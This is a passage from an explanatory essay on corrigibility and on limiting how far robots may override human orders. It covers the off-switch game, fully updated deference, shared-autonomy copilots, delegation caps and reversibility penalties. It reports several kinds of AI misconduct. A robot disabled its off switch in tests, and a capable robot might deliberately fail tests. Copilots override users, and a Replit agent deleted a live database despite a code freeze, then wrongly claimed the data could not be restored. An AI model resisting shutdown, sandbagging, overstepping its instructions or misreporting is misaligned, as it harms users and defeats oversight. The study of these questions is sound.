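These studies could measure overconfidence because their questions have known answers. A traveller's preferences have no such answers to check against, so a designer who raises the threshold to allow for overconfidence usually has to guess how overconfident the robot is. Several of the models were also small, and larger ones may do better.

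### Fully updated deference

A robot may not need to notice its own error if it is unsure what a person wants, because that uncertainty gives it a reason to let her correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this with a robot that can act or first let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the planned action is worth $U$ to her and being switched off is worth 0. Acting then has an expected value of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, and letting her decide has an expected value of $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, assuming that she decides correctly. If $U$ is equally likely to be 3 or −1, acting is worth 1 and letting her decide is worth 1.5. If the robot is certain that $U$ is 3, both options are worth 3, and any chance that she switches it off by mistake makes acting better.

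The objection known as fully updated deference starts from that last case. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The robot accepts correction because the person knows something about her preferences that it doesn't.
2. As evidence accumulates, the robot learns what she knows, until further evidence isn't worth collecting.
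3. If its prior excludes her true preferences, or if it is wrong about how she errs, it can end up confident of the wrong preferences.
4. It will then explain her objections as mistakes.

The robot therefore stops accepting correction when the traveller most needs to correct it. A confidence threshold doesn't prevent this, because the robot's confidence rises whether or not its model is right. Suppose the robot starts with no opinion about the two flights and assumes a noise level of 1. After three orders for the later flight, it will be 98% confident that an order for the early one is a mistake, even if the traveller has a hidden reason. A 95% threshold would keep it from overriding her on only the first few trips. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives a simpler example, in which a robot convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream goes on believing it when they ask for chocolate.

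The robot may also resist shutdown before it is confident. If it expects to learn more by staying on, it can refuse to shut down, collect the evidence and act on it later. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that the robot might have a reason to disable the switch first if it had other sources of information, but in the paper's model the person's decision is the only source.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks what the colour is and carries on. The essay also reports a reply to Yudkowsky from Stuart Russell, a co-author of *Should Robots be Obedient?*, that an AI could become certain of such a goal only if its prior gave every other goal a probability of zero. He says an AI with a reasonable prior would act cautiously,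 ask permission and keep observing. He adds that if its final goal were close enough to the right one to give people 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would still do far better than on their own.

Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He also thinks any learning rule people now know how to write down would settle on something far from what they really want. According to the essay, the crux is whether the AI can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

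Russell's 99.9% depends on the outcome being nearly right, but a nearly right model doesn't guarantee that. The traveller's robot misjudges one trip in ten, but it overrides mainly on those trips, so most of its overrides do harm.

Defenders of Russell's approach also argue that the objection is really about wrong priors, not learning. If the prior includes the person's true preferences and the robot knows exactly how she errs, a robot that has learned everything and still refuses an order is probably right to refuse, for her sake. On this view, a more capable robot should make fewer mistakes. But greater capability mostly corrects errors about facts. The robot's model also determines which preferences it considers and what it takes a person's behaviour to mean, and if those assumptions are wrong, the robot has no reason to regard its conclusion as a mistake.

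The objection does show that uncertainty about preferences can't replace a learning method that eventually gets them right. Some researchers want robots to accept correction because they expect the learning to go wrong, and uncertainty can protect against such failures for a while but not in the long run. With only two possible preferences, the traveller's robot became overconfident within a few trips, but with thousands of possibilities it could take much longer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* gives a reason to doubt that designers can make the uncertainty last. The robot would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

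### A permanent minimum of obedience

A designer can instead require some obedience regardless of what the robot has learned. The simplest way is to keep the probability of obeying in policy mixing from falling below a fixed value $c$. This is a poor tradeoff because the advantage becomes $(1-c)\Delta$, so a 10% minimum gives up 10% of the benefit if the model is right and prevents only 10% of the harm if it is wrong.

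The expected value changes linearly with the minimum, so a minimum between 0 and 1 is never the best choice on average. Suppose that overriding the early-flight order gains 2 if the traveller has no hidden reasons and loses 3.2 if she does. If the designer thinks the chance of hidden reasons is below 38%, any minimum lowers the expected value. Above 38%, complete obedience is better than partial obedience. If the traveller rates her trips, though, a random minimum would let the designer fairly compare the trips on which the robot obeyed at random with those on which it overrode her.

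It makes more sense to guarantee obedience only for certain orders, chosen for their stakes. If a needless shutdown loses 1 unit of value and ignoring a necessary one loses 50, the robot should obey a shutdown order whenever the chance that the order is right exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. A designer who can't rule out a 2% chance of error in the model should therefore make the robot always obey that order. Needless shutdowns will then lose some value, but not much if people rarely order them.

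Two recent proposals build in this kind of guarantee. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives shutdown strict priority over the task, however confident the robot is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts a given goal into one under which an AI accepts changes to that goal and has no reason to prevent them or bring them about. According to the paper, the method works for any starting goal, whereas the result in *The Off-Switch Game* requires an AI that is already trying to serve the person's preferences.

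Even if shutdown is guaranteed, the robot can still override every other kind of order. The traveller can always switch her robot off, but she first has to notice that it has booked the wrong flight, and by then the ticket may be non-refundable.

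## Limiting how far the robot may depart from the order

A confidence threshold controls when the robot may override an order, but not what it does next. A deviation limit restricts the departure itself. Designers use three kinds:

- A distance limit keeps the robot's action close to the one ordered. A heating system might be free to choose any temperature within one degree of the setting.
- A lost-value limit makes the robot follow an order unless it expects the order to be worse than the best action by more than a set amount.
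- An intervention budget caps how many times the robot may step in, for instance three times a month.

Even if the robot's model of the person is wrong, a distance limit or a budget still holds, because enforcing it takes only a measurement or a count. The robot could exceed a lost-value limit, though, because it relies on that model to estimate how much value the order would lose.

### What a small step is worth

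Suppose a person sets the heating, and her discomfort is the square of the gap, in degrees, between the room's temperature and the one that would suit her best. Her setting has a random error with variance 4, so it is typically 2 degrees off. The robot has its own estimate of the best temperature, with an independent error of variance 1. If it moves a fraction $w$ of the way from her setting to its estimate, her expected loss is

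$$L(w)=4(1-w)^2+w^2$$

Obeying her setting gives a loss of 4, and going all the way to the robot's estimate gives a loss of 1. Moving 80% of the way is best, with a loss of 0.8, because her setting still carries some information. A robot that treated the setting as evidence would choose this itself. Moving only 20% of the way gives a loss of 2.6. This small move achieves nearly half the improvement of the full move, because under squared error the first part of a correction reduces the loss most.

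Suppose she has a newborn baby and wants the room 5 degrees warmer than the robot estimates, because its model has no feature for babies. A hidden bias of $b$ in the robot's estimate adds $b^2w^2$ to the loss. With a bias of 5, the loss is 26 if the robot goes all the way to its estimate, 16.8 if it goes 80% of the way, and 3.6 if it goes 20% of the way. Only the 20% step still beats obedience. It does so for biases up to 5.9, compared with 2.2 for the 80% step.

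The assumption that the two errors are independent is doubtful, because the robot learned what she wants from her own past settings. Suppose her thermometer hangs in a draught, which gives her a persistent error with variance 1, and her day-to-day errors have variance 3. A robot that averages many of her settings removes the day-to-day errors but keeps the persistent one. The two variances are still 4 and 1, but the expected loss becomes $1+3(1-w)^2$. No mixture can now bring the expected loss below 1, and the 20% step lowers it by 1.1 relative to obedience instead of 1.4. The robot can't detect the persistent error from her settings, because it looks the same as a preference.

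A hard cap on the robot's departure from the setting limits the harm, whereas moving a fixed fraction of the way to its estimate doesn't, because the step grows with the error in the estimate. The last row of this table is for a robot that moves towards its estimate but never more than one degree from the setting, with normally distributed errors. Confusing Fahrenheit with Celsius would cause a bias of roughly 50.

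| Policy | Loss with no bias | With a bias of 5 | With a bias of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Move 20% of the way | 2.6 | 3.6 | 102.6 |
| Move 80% of the way | 0.8 | 16.8 | 1,600.8 |
| Go all the way | 1 | 26 | 2,501 |
| Go towards the estimate, by at most one degree | 2.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

The capped robot keeps over 60% of the largest possible benefit, and a constant bias of any size raises her loss by at most 1 compared with obedience. A designer who thinks the chance of a serious bias is below two-thirds should therefore prefer the capped robot to an obedient one. Even if the robot were given the right temperature and always moved away from it, the loss would rise to at most 8.2. *Friend or Foe* (2025) analyses that kind of worst case, in which a designer doesn't know whether an AI's goal is to help or to do harm, and examines how to restrict the AI's information and discretion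 so that the risk stays bounded.

### When a small change has a large effect

The cap works for the living room because discomfort grows gradually. If moving the action by one unit never changes its value by more than $K$, a cap of $D$ limits the harm to $KD$. In a greenhouse on a cold night, a one-degree change can freeze the plants, so $K$ is very large and a one-degree cap gives little protection. The cap protects even less in software, where changing one digit of an account number is a tiny edit but can send the payment to a stranger.

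One remedy is to measure the robot's departure by its consequences. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers a program that has a flawed reward function and a tolerable existing policy, called the base policy. The flawed reward tracks the true one well enough while the program behaves as the base policy does, but stops tracking it once the program strongly optimises the flawed reward. The paper therefore penalises the program for visiting different situations from those the base policy would visit, and not just for choosing different actions. For example, a single unusual command that wipes a disk hardly changes the program's overall mix of actions, but it changes everything that happens afterwards. In the paper's experiments, the penalty could prevent the program from exploiting the flawed reward while still letting it improve on the base policy.

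That success depends on good departures being closer to the base policy than bad ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in small grid worlds by training a safe policy, one that exploited the flawed reward, and one that maximised the true reward. In many cases, no penalty strength ranked the truly best policy above both others. A weak penalty leaves the exploiting policy ranked first because it scores higher on the flawed reward, and a penalty strong enough to rule it out also rules out the real improvement. The same would happen with orders whenever the helpful override and the harmful one are equally far from what the person said.

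### Copilots that stay close to the pilot

Roboticists have tried out deviation limits on vehicles and arms that a person and a program steer together, an arrangement known as shared autonomy. They call the person the pilot and the program the copilot. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a lost-value limit. Their copilot rules out every action that it considers much worse than the best one, and of the rest it takes the one most similar to the pilot's command $o$:

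$$a=\arg\max_{a'} f(a',o)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q'(s,a')\ge(1-\alpha)\,Q'(s,a^*)$$

Here $f$ measures similarity, $a^*$ is the best action by the copilot's estimate, and $Q'$ is how much better an action is than the worst one available. The tolerance $\alpha$ runs from 0, where only the best action is acceptable, to 1, where every action is acceptable and the copilot always obeys. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 6 and 0, and the pilot orders the one worth 6. With a tolerance of 0.5, any action worth at least 5 is acceptable, so the copilot obeys. With a tolerance of 0.2, an action must be worth at least 8, so the copilot overrides the order.

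Doubling all the values or adding the same amount to each leaves the rule unchanged, which suits a robot that can't learn the absolute size of a loss from orders. But a given tolerance therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed loss. If the worst available action were worth −990 and the best 10, a copilot with a tolerance of 0.5 would accept an order worth −490. The presence of a disastrous option makes the copilot far more permissive about other orders, even if nobody would order the disastrous one.

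Reddy and colleagues tested the rule in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. The pilot can see the flags and the copilot can't, so the copilot has to learn from the pilot's commands where to go. They simulated three kinds of flawed pilot:

| Simulated pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot | Best tolerance |
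|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy: repeats its last action 85% of the time | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% | about 0.5 |
| Noisy: acts at random 30% of the time | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% | about 0.5 |
| Sensor: steers towards the flags but never uses the main engine | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% | 0 |

The success and crash figures come from runs with tolerances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. The last column comes from a separate test that varied the tolerance and adjusted the reward to help the sensor pilot. The sensor pilot's commands ignore gravity, so a craft that followed them would crash, but they show where the flags are. It therefore makes sense for the copilot to learn from these commands and carry them out only when they happen to be the best actions. The laggy and noisy pilots' commands are mostly good, so it makes sense to follow them most of the time.

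The copilot also has to suit the pilot. The sensor pilot reached the flags in 46% of flights with a copilot that had trained with it, but never with one that had trained with the laggy pilot.

Twelve people then played an easier version of the game, in which the craft had sturdier legs, with the tolerance set to 0.6. Each of them succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot than without it. The teams also succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but they crashed more often. In simulation, the copilot alone mostly stayed safe but made little progress, crashing in 16% of flights and reaching the flags in under 3%. This suggests that the teams crashed more often because following the pilot towards the flags also meant following some of the pilot's mistakes. Some players felt the copilot steadied the craft too much at the expense of descending.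 A pilot study with a real drone showed the same pattern, though its four participants are too few for a firm conclusion.

In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020), a copilot adds a correction to the pilot's command. Training makes the average correction as small as possible while keeping a safety score above a required level. The score mainly measures whether the copilot avoids crashes, and the copilot has no information about where the pilot wants to go. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) had used a similar rule for a simulated race car and a balancing robot. Its program predicts the results of more than 10,000 possible commands, passes the user's command on almost unchanged if it looks safe, and otherwise substitutes the nearest safe one. The program made 20 users safer without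 any information about their goals.

Neither method sets a hard limit on the correction, which can be as large as safety seems to require. In Schaff and Walter's drone simulation, one copilot cut a laggy pilot's crashes from 23% to 1%, but it also cut the pilot's successes from 68% to 6%, because it prevented crashes by keeping the drone from going anywhere. A copilot trained on imitations of real people did better. In Lunar Lander, all 16 participants succeeded significantly more often with it, in 90% of flights on average. With the drone, only 7 of 16 succeeded significantly more often, and a common complaint was that the copilot overrode their commands in order to steady the drone until time ran out.

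Recent copilots handle much finer work. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a real robot arm that meshes gears, inserts pegs and threads nuts, with less than a millimetre to spare. The copilot adds a small correction to each of the operator's movements, and a fixed scale factor sets the size of these corrections. The researchers trained it with a simulated operator, which they made from less than five minutes of recordings of people using the arm. In tests with 16 people, success on the tasks improved by as much as 30%.

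The simulations by Sha and colleagues also show that, in tasks that require millimetre precision, a copilot with a bad model of its operator can ruin an expert's work without ever moving the arm far from where the expert wanted it. They trained a second copilot in the same way, except that its simulated operator was a neural network imitating the recordings. When they paired it with a simulated expert, the expert's progress score fell from 0.99 to 0.44 on the peg task and from 0.61 to zero on the nut task. The better copilot raised the nut score to 0.74 and lowered the peg score slightly, to 0.93.

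Other recent systems give the machine more of the task. *Assistron* (2026) combines a user's input with an off-the-shelf model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. In one demonstration, the model worked alone for more than half the time, but the user still had to step in to get the task done. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports that 11 of 12 users preferred its new method to the alternatives. They complained that one earlier assistant often resisted their inputs and that another kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal.

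### Budgets for interventions

*On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of making interventions rare. Under a hard budget, the copilot may override the pilot a fixed number of times per game and then has to obey. Under a soft penalty, it loses a fixed amount of reward for each override, but the number of overrides is unlimited. The experiments used only simulated pilots, in Lunar Lander and Super Mario Bros.

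The penalty did best in almost every comparison. In Super Mario Bros., it came close to the best possible score while overriding only 21% of actions. The budget did very badly with the laggy pilot, which takes many more steps to finish a game, so the copilot uses up the budget before the end. A third version adjusts the penalty automatically to reach a chosen rate, such as 10% of actions, but it often exceeded that rate because some overrides were worth more than the penalty.

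A penalty of $\lambda$ amounts to a lost-value limit, since the robot overrides only when it expects to gain more than $\lambda$, so it has the same weakness. If the robot doesn't know about the traveller's hidden reasons for flying early, it expects to gain 2 from every override. A penalty of 1 then stops no overrides, and a penalty of 3 stops them all, including those that would help a traveller without hidden reasons.

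A budget caps the number of overrides, however wrong the robot is. In the earlier example of two travellers whom the robot can't tell apart, each orders the early flight on about 12 trips in 100, and each override leaves the first traveller 3.2 worse off or the second 2 better off. Over 100 trips, unlimited overriding leads to a loss of about 38 for the first or a gain of about 24 for the second. A budget of three overrides reduces these to 9.6 and 6. Because it cuts harm and benefit in the same proportion, the budget is no better on this measure than making the robot obey at random. But it also caps the total harm however many trips the traveller takes, and if expected gains vary, the robot can save its overrides for the largest. That last advantage disappears if the robot's model is wrong about which gains are large.

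A budget also doesn't limit the size of each departure, so a designer who wants to bound the total needs a distance limit as well. A distance limit alone would allow repeated departures, which was the problem with MCAS.

The person can also decide when the machine steps in. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) tested this with clinicians who used a robot to steer instruments through model blood vessels. When they chose which sections of the route to hand to an AI, they succeeded slightly more often than when they did all the steering, even though the AI performed poorly alone. The clinicians presumably knew where the AI was likely to fail, which is information that an AI with a wrong model lacks.

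### Optimal delegation

Economists have a theory of how much freedom to give an agent that knows more than the person it serves but wants something slightly different. In Bengt Holmström's classic 1984 model, the person can't pay the agent to do what she wants, so she fixes a set of permitted choices and lets the agent pick from it.

In the simplest case, the right choice $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows $\theta$ but prefers $\theta+b$, where $b$ is its bias, and the person loses the square of the difference between the agent's choice and $\theta$. If she permits everything up to a cap $c$, the agent takes $\theta+b$ when it can and $c$ otherwise. For a cap of at least $b$, her expected loss is

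$$L(c)=\underbrace{(c-b)\,b^2}_{\text{cap not reached}}+\underbrace{\int_{c-b}^{1}(c-\theta)^2\,d\theta}_{\text{cap reached}}=c\,b^2+\frac{(1-c)^3}{3}-\frac{2b^3}{3}$$

The derivative is $b^2-(1-c)^2$, which is zero at $c=1-b$. This cap constrains the agent whenever $\theta$ is between $1-2b$ and 1, an interval whose midpoint is $1-b$. The cap is therefore the choice she would make herself if she knew only that the agent wanted to go at least that far.

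Suppose a robot buys things for someone. The right amount to spend can be anywhere from \$0 to \$100, and the robot is biased toward overspending by a fixed amount. The table shows the person's loss as a percentage of what they would lose if they always told the robot to spend \$50.

| Overspending | Best cap | Loss with no cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$10 | \$90 | 12% | 10% |
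| \$25 | \$75 | 75% | 50% |
| \$40 | \$60 | 192% | 90% |
| \$50 | \$50 | 300% | 100% |

A cap adds little when the bias is small, because the robot does well without one. When the bias reaches half the range, the robot spends exactly \$50 whatever it knows, so the person giving the order gains nothing from its information. Even the best cap sometimes keeps spending too low. If the right amount is \$95, both of them would prefer to exceed a \$75 cap, but a robot allowed to spend more would do so too often.

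Holmström proved that permitting a single range of choices is best in this uniform case. Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that permitting just two choices may be better if the bias depends strongly on $\theta$. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek worked out the best permitted set for much more general preferences and found that a single range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the person's.

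Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the theory to AI agents, where the cap could be a limit on spending, on the use of tools or on what the agent may authorise. They allow for a designer who doesn't know the bias. If its average is $\bar b$ and its variance $\sigma^2$, and no possible bias exceeds the resulting cap, the best cap is

$$c=1-\sqrt{\bar b^2+\sigma^2}$$

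If the robot is equally likely to overspend by \$5 or \$35, its average bias is \$20, which would call for a cap of \$80 if it were certain. The designer should instead set the cap at \$75, as if the bias were certainly \$25. Uncertainty about the bias lowers the best cap because large biases do disproportionate harm.

The person giving the order can't set a better cap on departures by asking the robot how biased it is and allowing more freedom to robots that report less bias, because the most biased robots would also claim to be unbiased. Testing the robot's capability may help. Bergemann and colleagues show that if more capable robots are less biased, she can safely give more freedom to those that pass harder tests. If more capable robots are more biased, the tests don't help her set caps, because a capable robot can fail on purpose to get the looser cap meant for a weak one.

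These results rely on the designer knowing the direction of the bias. A robot with a missing feature might spend too much on one purchase and too little on the next, and a cap on spending does not prevent underspending. The designer then needs limits on both sides, and it is natural to centre them on the person's order. The order also carries information about what the person wants this time, which the economic model leaves out.

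When a robot makes several decisions, it can be better to limit them together than separately. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds that, with two decisions, it can be best to fix the sum and leave the difference to the agent. Suppose a robot books a flight and a hotel for a traveller and, without limits, would spend \$40 too much on each. A fixed total prevents it from overspending overall, and because it exaggerates both amounts equally, it divides the money exactly as the traveller would. If the right amounts are independent and each is anywhere from \$0 to \$100, a fixed total of \$100 halves her loss compared with spending \$50 on each, while separate caps reduce it by only a tenth. But if the robot overrates only hotels, it will take money from the flight to pay for a better room.

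Herrmann and colleagues prove that a person should let an agent whose values differ from hers make every kind of decision only if the two are almost perfectly aligned. Permitted ranges also avoid this requirement. A biased robot that may spend up to \$75 on household purchases needs to meet a much lower standard of alignment.

### How people respond to a limited robot

All these calculations assume that the person's orders stay the same, but people notice what the robot does and change what they ask for. Suppose someone wants the room at 25 degrees, and the robot estimates that 20 would suit her and sets the temperature 20% of the way from her order to its estimate. If she orders 25, she gets 24. If she orders 26.25, she gets 25. Limiting the robot's departure lets her compensate in this way, which she couldn't do with a fully autonomous robot whose estimate ignored her order.

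Limiting how far a robot may depart from an order can give people a reason to misstate what they want. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) proves that this happens whenever a restriction on a machine that acts for someone changes the outcome she would get by honestly stating her preferences but leaves the outcome she wants reachable. For example, if she wants 25 degrees and honesty gets her 24, she does better by making some other statement that would get her 25.

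In the heating example, a robot that learns from her exaggerated settings raises its estimate, so she needs to exaggerate less, and both can settle at 25. But if the robot attributes the high settings to error because its model has no feature for the baby, she has to keep exaggerating. Sha and colleagues list this kind of adaptation as a limitation of their method, because their copilot trains on recordings of people working without help.

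Help can also make people worse at the task. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) tested 60 people in two simulated driving tasks and found that conventional shared control, which blends the driver's steering with the machine's, held back drivers' improvement. A version that guided drivers towards situations they were ready to learn from produced up to seven times the gain in unassisted skill, with half as many collisions as practising alone. The variance of 4 in the person's settings therefore depends partly on how the robot behaves. If years of small corrections raise it to 9, the best step for an unbiased robot rises from 80% to 90% of the way, which strengthens the case for overriding her.

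## Allowing only departures that can be undone

A designer can allow the robot only those departures from an order that someone can undo later, instead of limiting how large they are. Suppose a woman tells her assistant program to leave her files and email alone, and it moves 10,000 files into new folders. That is a large departure, but if the program keeps a log, one command puts every file back. Sending a one-line email to her employer in her name is a much smaller departure, but she can't take it back once he has read it. A rule based on reversibility would allow the tidying and forbid the email, whereas a limit on size might do the reverse.

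How reversible an action is depends on three things:

1. Whether anyone can get back to the earlier state.
2. What getting back costs in time, money or effort.
3. Whether anyone notices the mistake while there is still a way back.

All three can change with time. If the robot books a traveller on the wrong flight, she may be able to switch for free on the first day and for a fee over the next week. Once the right flight has left, she can't switch at all.

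Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an exact definition that covers the first condition and part of the second. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that plan $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount for time. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, reachability is the probability that the best plan ever reaches $y$. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, a state that takes 10 steps to restore has a reachability of 0.90, and one that takes 100 steps has 0.37. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out burdens other than time. It also assumes that someone is trying to get back, so it leaves out the third condition.

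### How undoing changes the threshold

When a right override gains 10 and a wrong one loses 90, the robot needs 90% confidence before it overrides. Suppose, though, that the person notices 95% of wrong overrides in time and can undo each one at a cost of 5. A wrong override then loses $0.95\times5+0.05\times90=9.25$ on average, and the threshold falls to $9.25/19.25$, or about 0.48. In general, if she notices a share $d$ of wrong overrides and undoing one costs $c$, the loss $l$ in the threshold formula becomes

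$$l'=d\,c+(1-d)\,l$$

The table varies the share she notices. The last column assumes, as before, that the robot's confidence is accurate and evenly spread, and that the designer sets the right threshold.

| Wrong overrides noticed in time | Expected loss from a wrong override | Threshold | Advantage per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 22 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
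| 95% | 9.25 | 0.48 | 2.6 |
| All | 5 | 0.33 | 3.3 |

With these stakes, noticing a departure matters more than reducing the loss from undoing it. The expected loss more than doubles if the share of departures noticed drops from 95% to 80%, but falls by only a quarter if the loss from undoing each one is halved.

Undoing also protects the person when the robot's model of her is wrong, because it relies on her own judgment after the override. Suppose a robot's overrides are right only 40% of the time, however confident it says it is. Without undoing, each override loses 50 on average. If she notices and undoes 95% of the wrong ones, the average loss falls to about 1.6.

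Lowering the threshold is dangerous if people don't catch the mistakes the designer expects them to catch. If she sets it at 0.48 and people notice only half of the wrong overrides, the robot loses about 2.6 per order, as much as she expected it to gain.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect this. In it, 73 experienced users of software agents rated ways in which agents depart from what users expect, and the failures they rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These are opinions about described scenarios, so they don't give a detection rate. But if the pattern is real, an average detection rate is misleading. Suppose half of all wrong overrides lose 10 and people always notice them, while the other half lose 170 and people notice 90% of them. The average loss is still 90 and the average detection rate is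 still 95%, but the expected loss is 13.25 instead of 9.25, and the threshold rises to 0.57.

People can also undo an override that was right. If the person reverses a fifth of these overrides, with a loss of 5 each time, the average gain from a right override falls from 10 to 7. That alone would raise the threshold from 0.48 to 0.57.

### Measuring what an action rules out

A robot that has to judge which departures are reversible needs a way to measure reversibility. The simplest measure is one minus the reachability of the earlier state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this measure gives the maximum penalty whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred, so a robot that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest.

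They tested the measure in a small grid where a robot has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box to the right, where it stays movable, or take a shorter route and push it into a corner, where it gets stuck for good. The robot can't fully undo even the push to the right, because after moving the box back it would be standing on the other side. Both pushes therefore received the maximum penalty, and the robot took the shorter route.

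Their alternative, relative reachability, looks at every possible state instead of only the earlier one. It compares the current state $x$ with a baseline state $b$ and averages, over all $N$ possible states $y$, how much harder each one has become to reach:

$$d(x;b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\max\{0,\;R(b;y)-R(x;y)\}$$

Pushing the box into the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else, so it now gets a larger penalty than pushing it to the right. The robot subtracts the penalty, multiplied by a fixed weight, from its reward for the task, so it can still do something irreversible if the reward is large enough. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which a strict rule against breaking eggs would prevent.

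The choice of baseline matters a great deal:

| Baseline | Problem |
|---|---|
| The state in which the robot started | The robot prevents changes that it didn't cause. In one test, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry diner could eat it. |
| The state if the robot had never acted | The robot reverses its own good work. It rescued a vase from the belt to earn a reward, then put it back to break. |
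| The state if the robot had skipped only its latest action | The robot ignores any harm that doing nothing would also have caused. |

The last baseline avoids the first two problems. But if a robot driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash and any coffee inside will spill, so the robot would incur no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a more sensible default for such cases, like following the road. For a robot that takes orders, the natural default is to obey. The penalty would then measure what overriding an order makes impossible that obeying it would have left possible.

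Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, compare goals instead of states. Besides its task, the robot gets a list of auxiliary goals. For each one, it compares the most it could achieve after taking action $a$ with the most it could achieve after doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

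The designer doesn't need to know which goals matter. Turner and colleagues chose the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent damage, because an action such as wedging a crate into a corner affects a wide range of goals. A robot that used this penalty and could plan ahead behaved well in all five of their test grids, while one that used relative reachability behaved well in three. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to the baseline and to how the penalty treats gains, so the result isn't evidence that comparing goals is better than comparing states.

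Their penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If someone is about to switch the robot off, disabling the switch increases what the robot can achieve on nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would allow it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives a similar reason for penalising changes in both directions. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage a robot from making improvements.

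A robot can also learn from recordings which actions are reversible. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), by Ferret, Nathan Grinsztajn and others, introduced a method for this, which Ferret explains in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The method trains a neural network to predict which of two shuffled events from a recording came first. A glass is always on the table before it lies in pieces on the floor, so the network learns to predict the order with high confidence. A rubber ball bounces back up, so the network can do no better than chance. If the network's confidence in the order exceeds a set level, the robot treats the change as irreversible.

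The robot can then either avoid irreversible actions completely or take them at a penalty. In a standard task where a cart balances a pole, even a program that chose actions at random kept the pole up for all 50,000 steps once a filter removed the irreversible ones, while ordinary learning programs typically managed fewer than 3,000. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, about half of the levels require at least one irreversible push, so a perfect filter would make them impossible. A program with the penalty solved almost all of them.

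### Mistakes about what can be undone

None of these measures uses the robot's estimate of what the person wants, so they still work if the robot has misjudged her noise level or how she weighs price against time. But they depend on the robot's model of the world, and each can fail in a different way.

Krakovna and colleagues gave their robot a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. Otherwise, the robot assumed that it couldn't get from one state to another until it had found a way. With little experience, such a robot treats too many actions as irreversible, which is usually safer than wrongly assuming that an action can be undone.

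The simpler version of Turner and colleagues' robot, which doesn't plan ahead, underestimates delayed effects. In one of their examples, the robot can disable its off switch at either of the first two steps. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so it measures little difference between doing nothing and disabling the switch immediately. With an auxiliary goal of staying on and their usual discount for time, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, whereas it would be 250 if the robot compared disabling the switch with being off. In the tests, this robot disabled the switch.

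When the method learns from recordings in which nobody ever closes a certain door, it can wrongly treat opening that door as irreversible. It also compares only events within a fixed length of time. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises it for missing reversals that take longer and for using the same confidence level in every situation. Ferret reports a related difficulty in Sokoban, where only about 1% of actions are irreversible but many others take several moves to undo, which makes them hard to recognise as reversible.

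All of the measures compare states only as the robot represents them, so they can miss changes that its model leaves out. Suppose a robot cancels the traveller's ticket and later rebooks her on the same flight. She has lost the seat beside her daughter, but the robot's model has no feature for who sits next to whom, so in that model the earlier state has been restored. To judge correctly whether it has, the robot must know which details she cares about, so an error in its model of her can still do harm.

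### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), he had the system in a code freeze, which is meant to prevent changes to live software, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data. He recovered the data himself, so the deletion was reversible and the agent was wrong, but he might have given up if he had believed it. Replit's chief executive said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and improve its rollback system.

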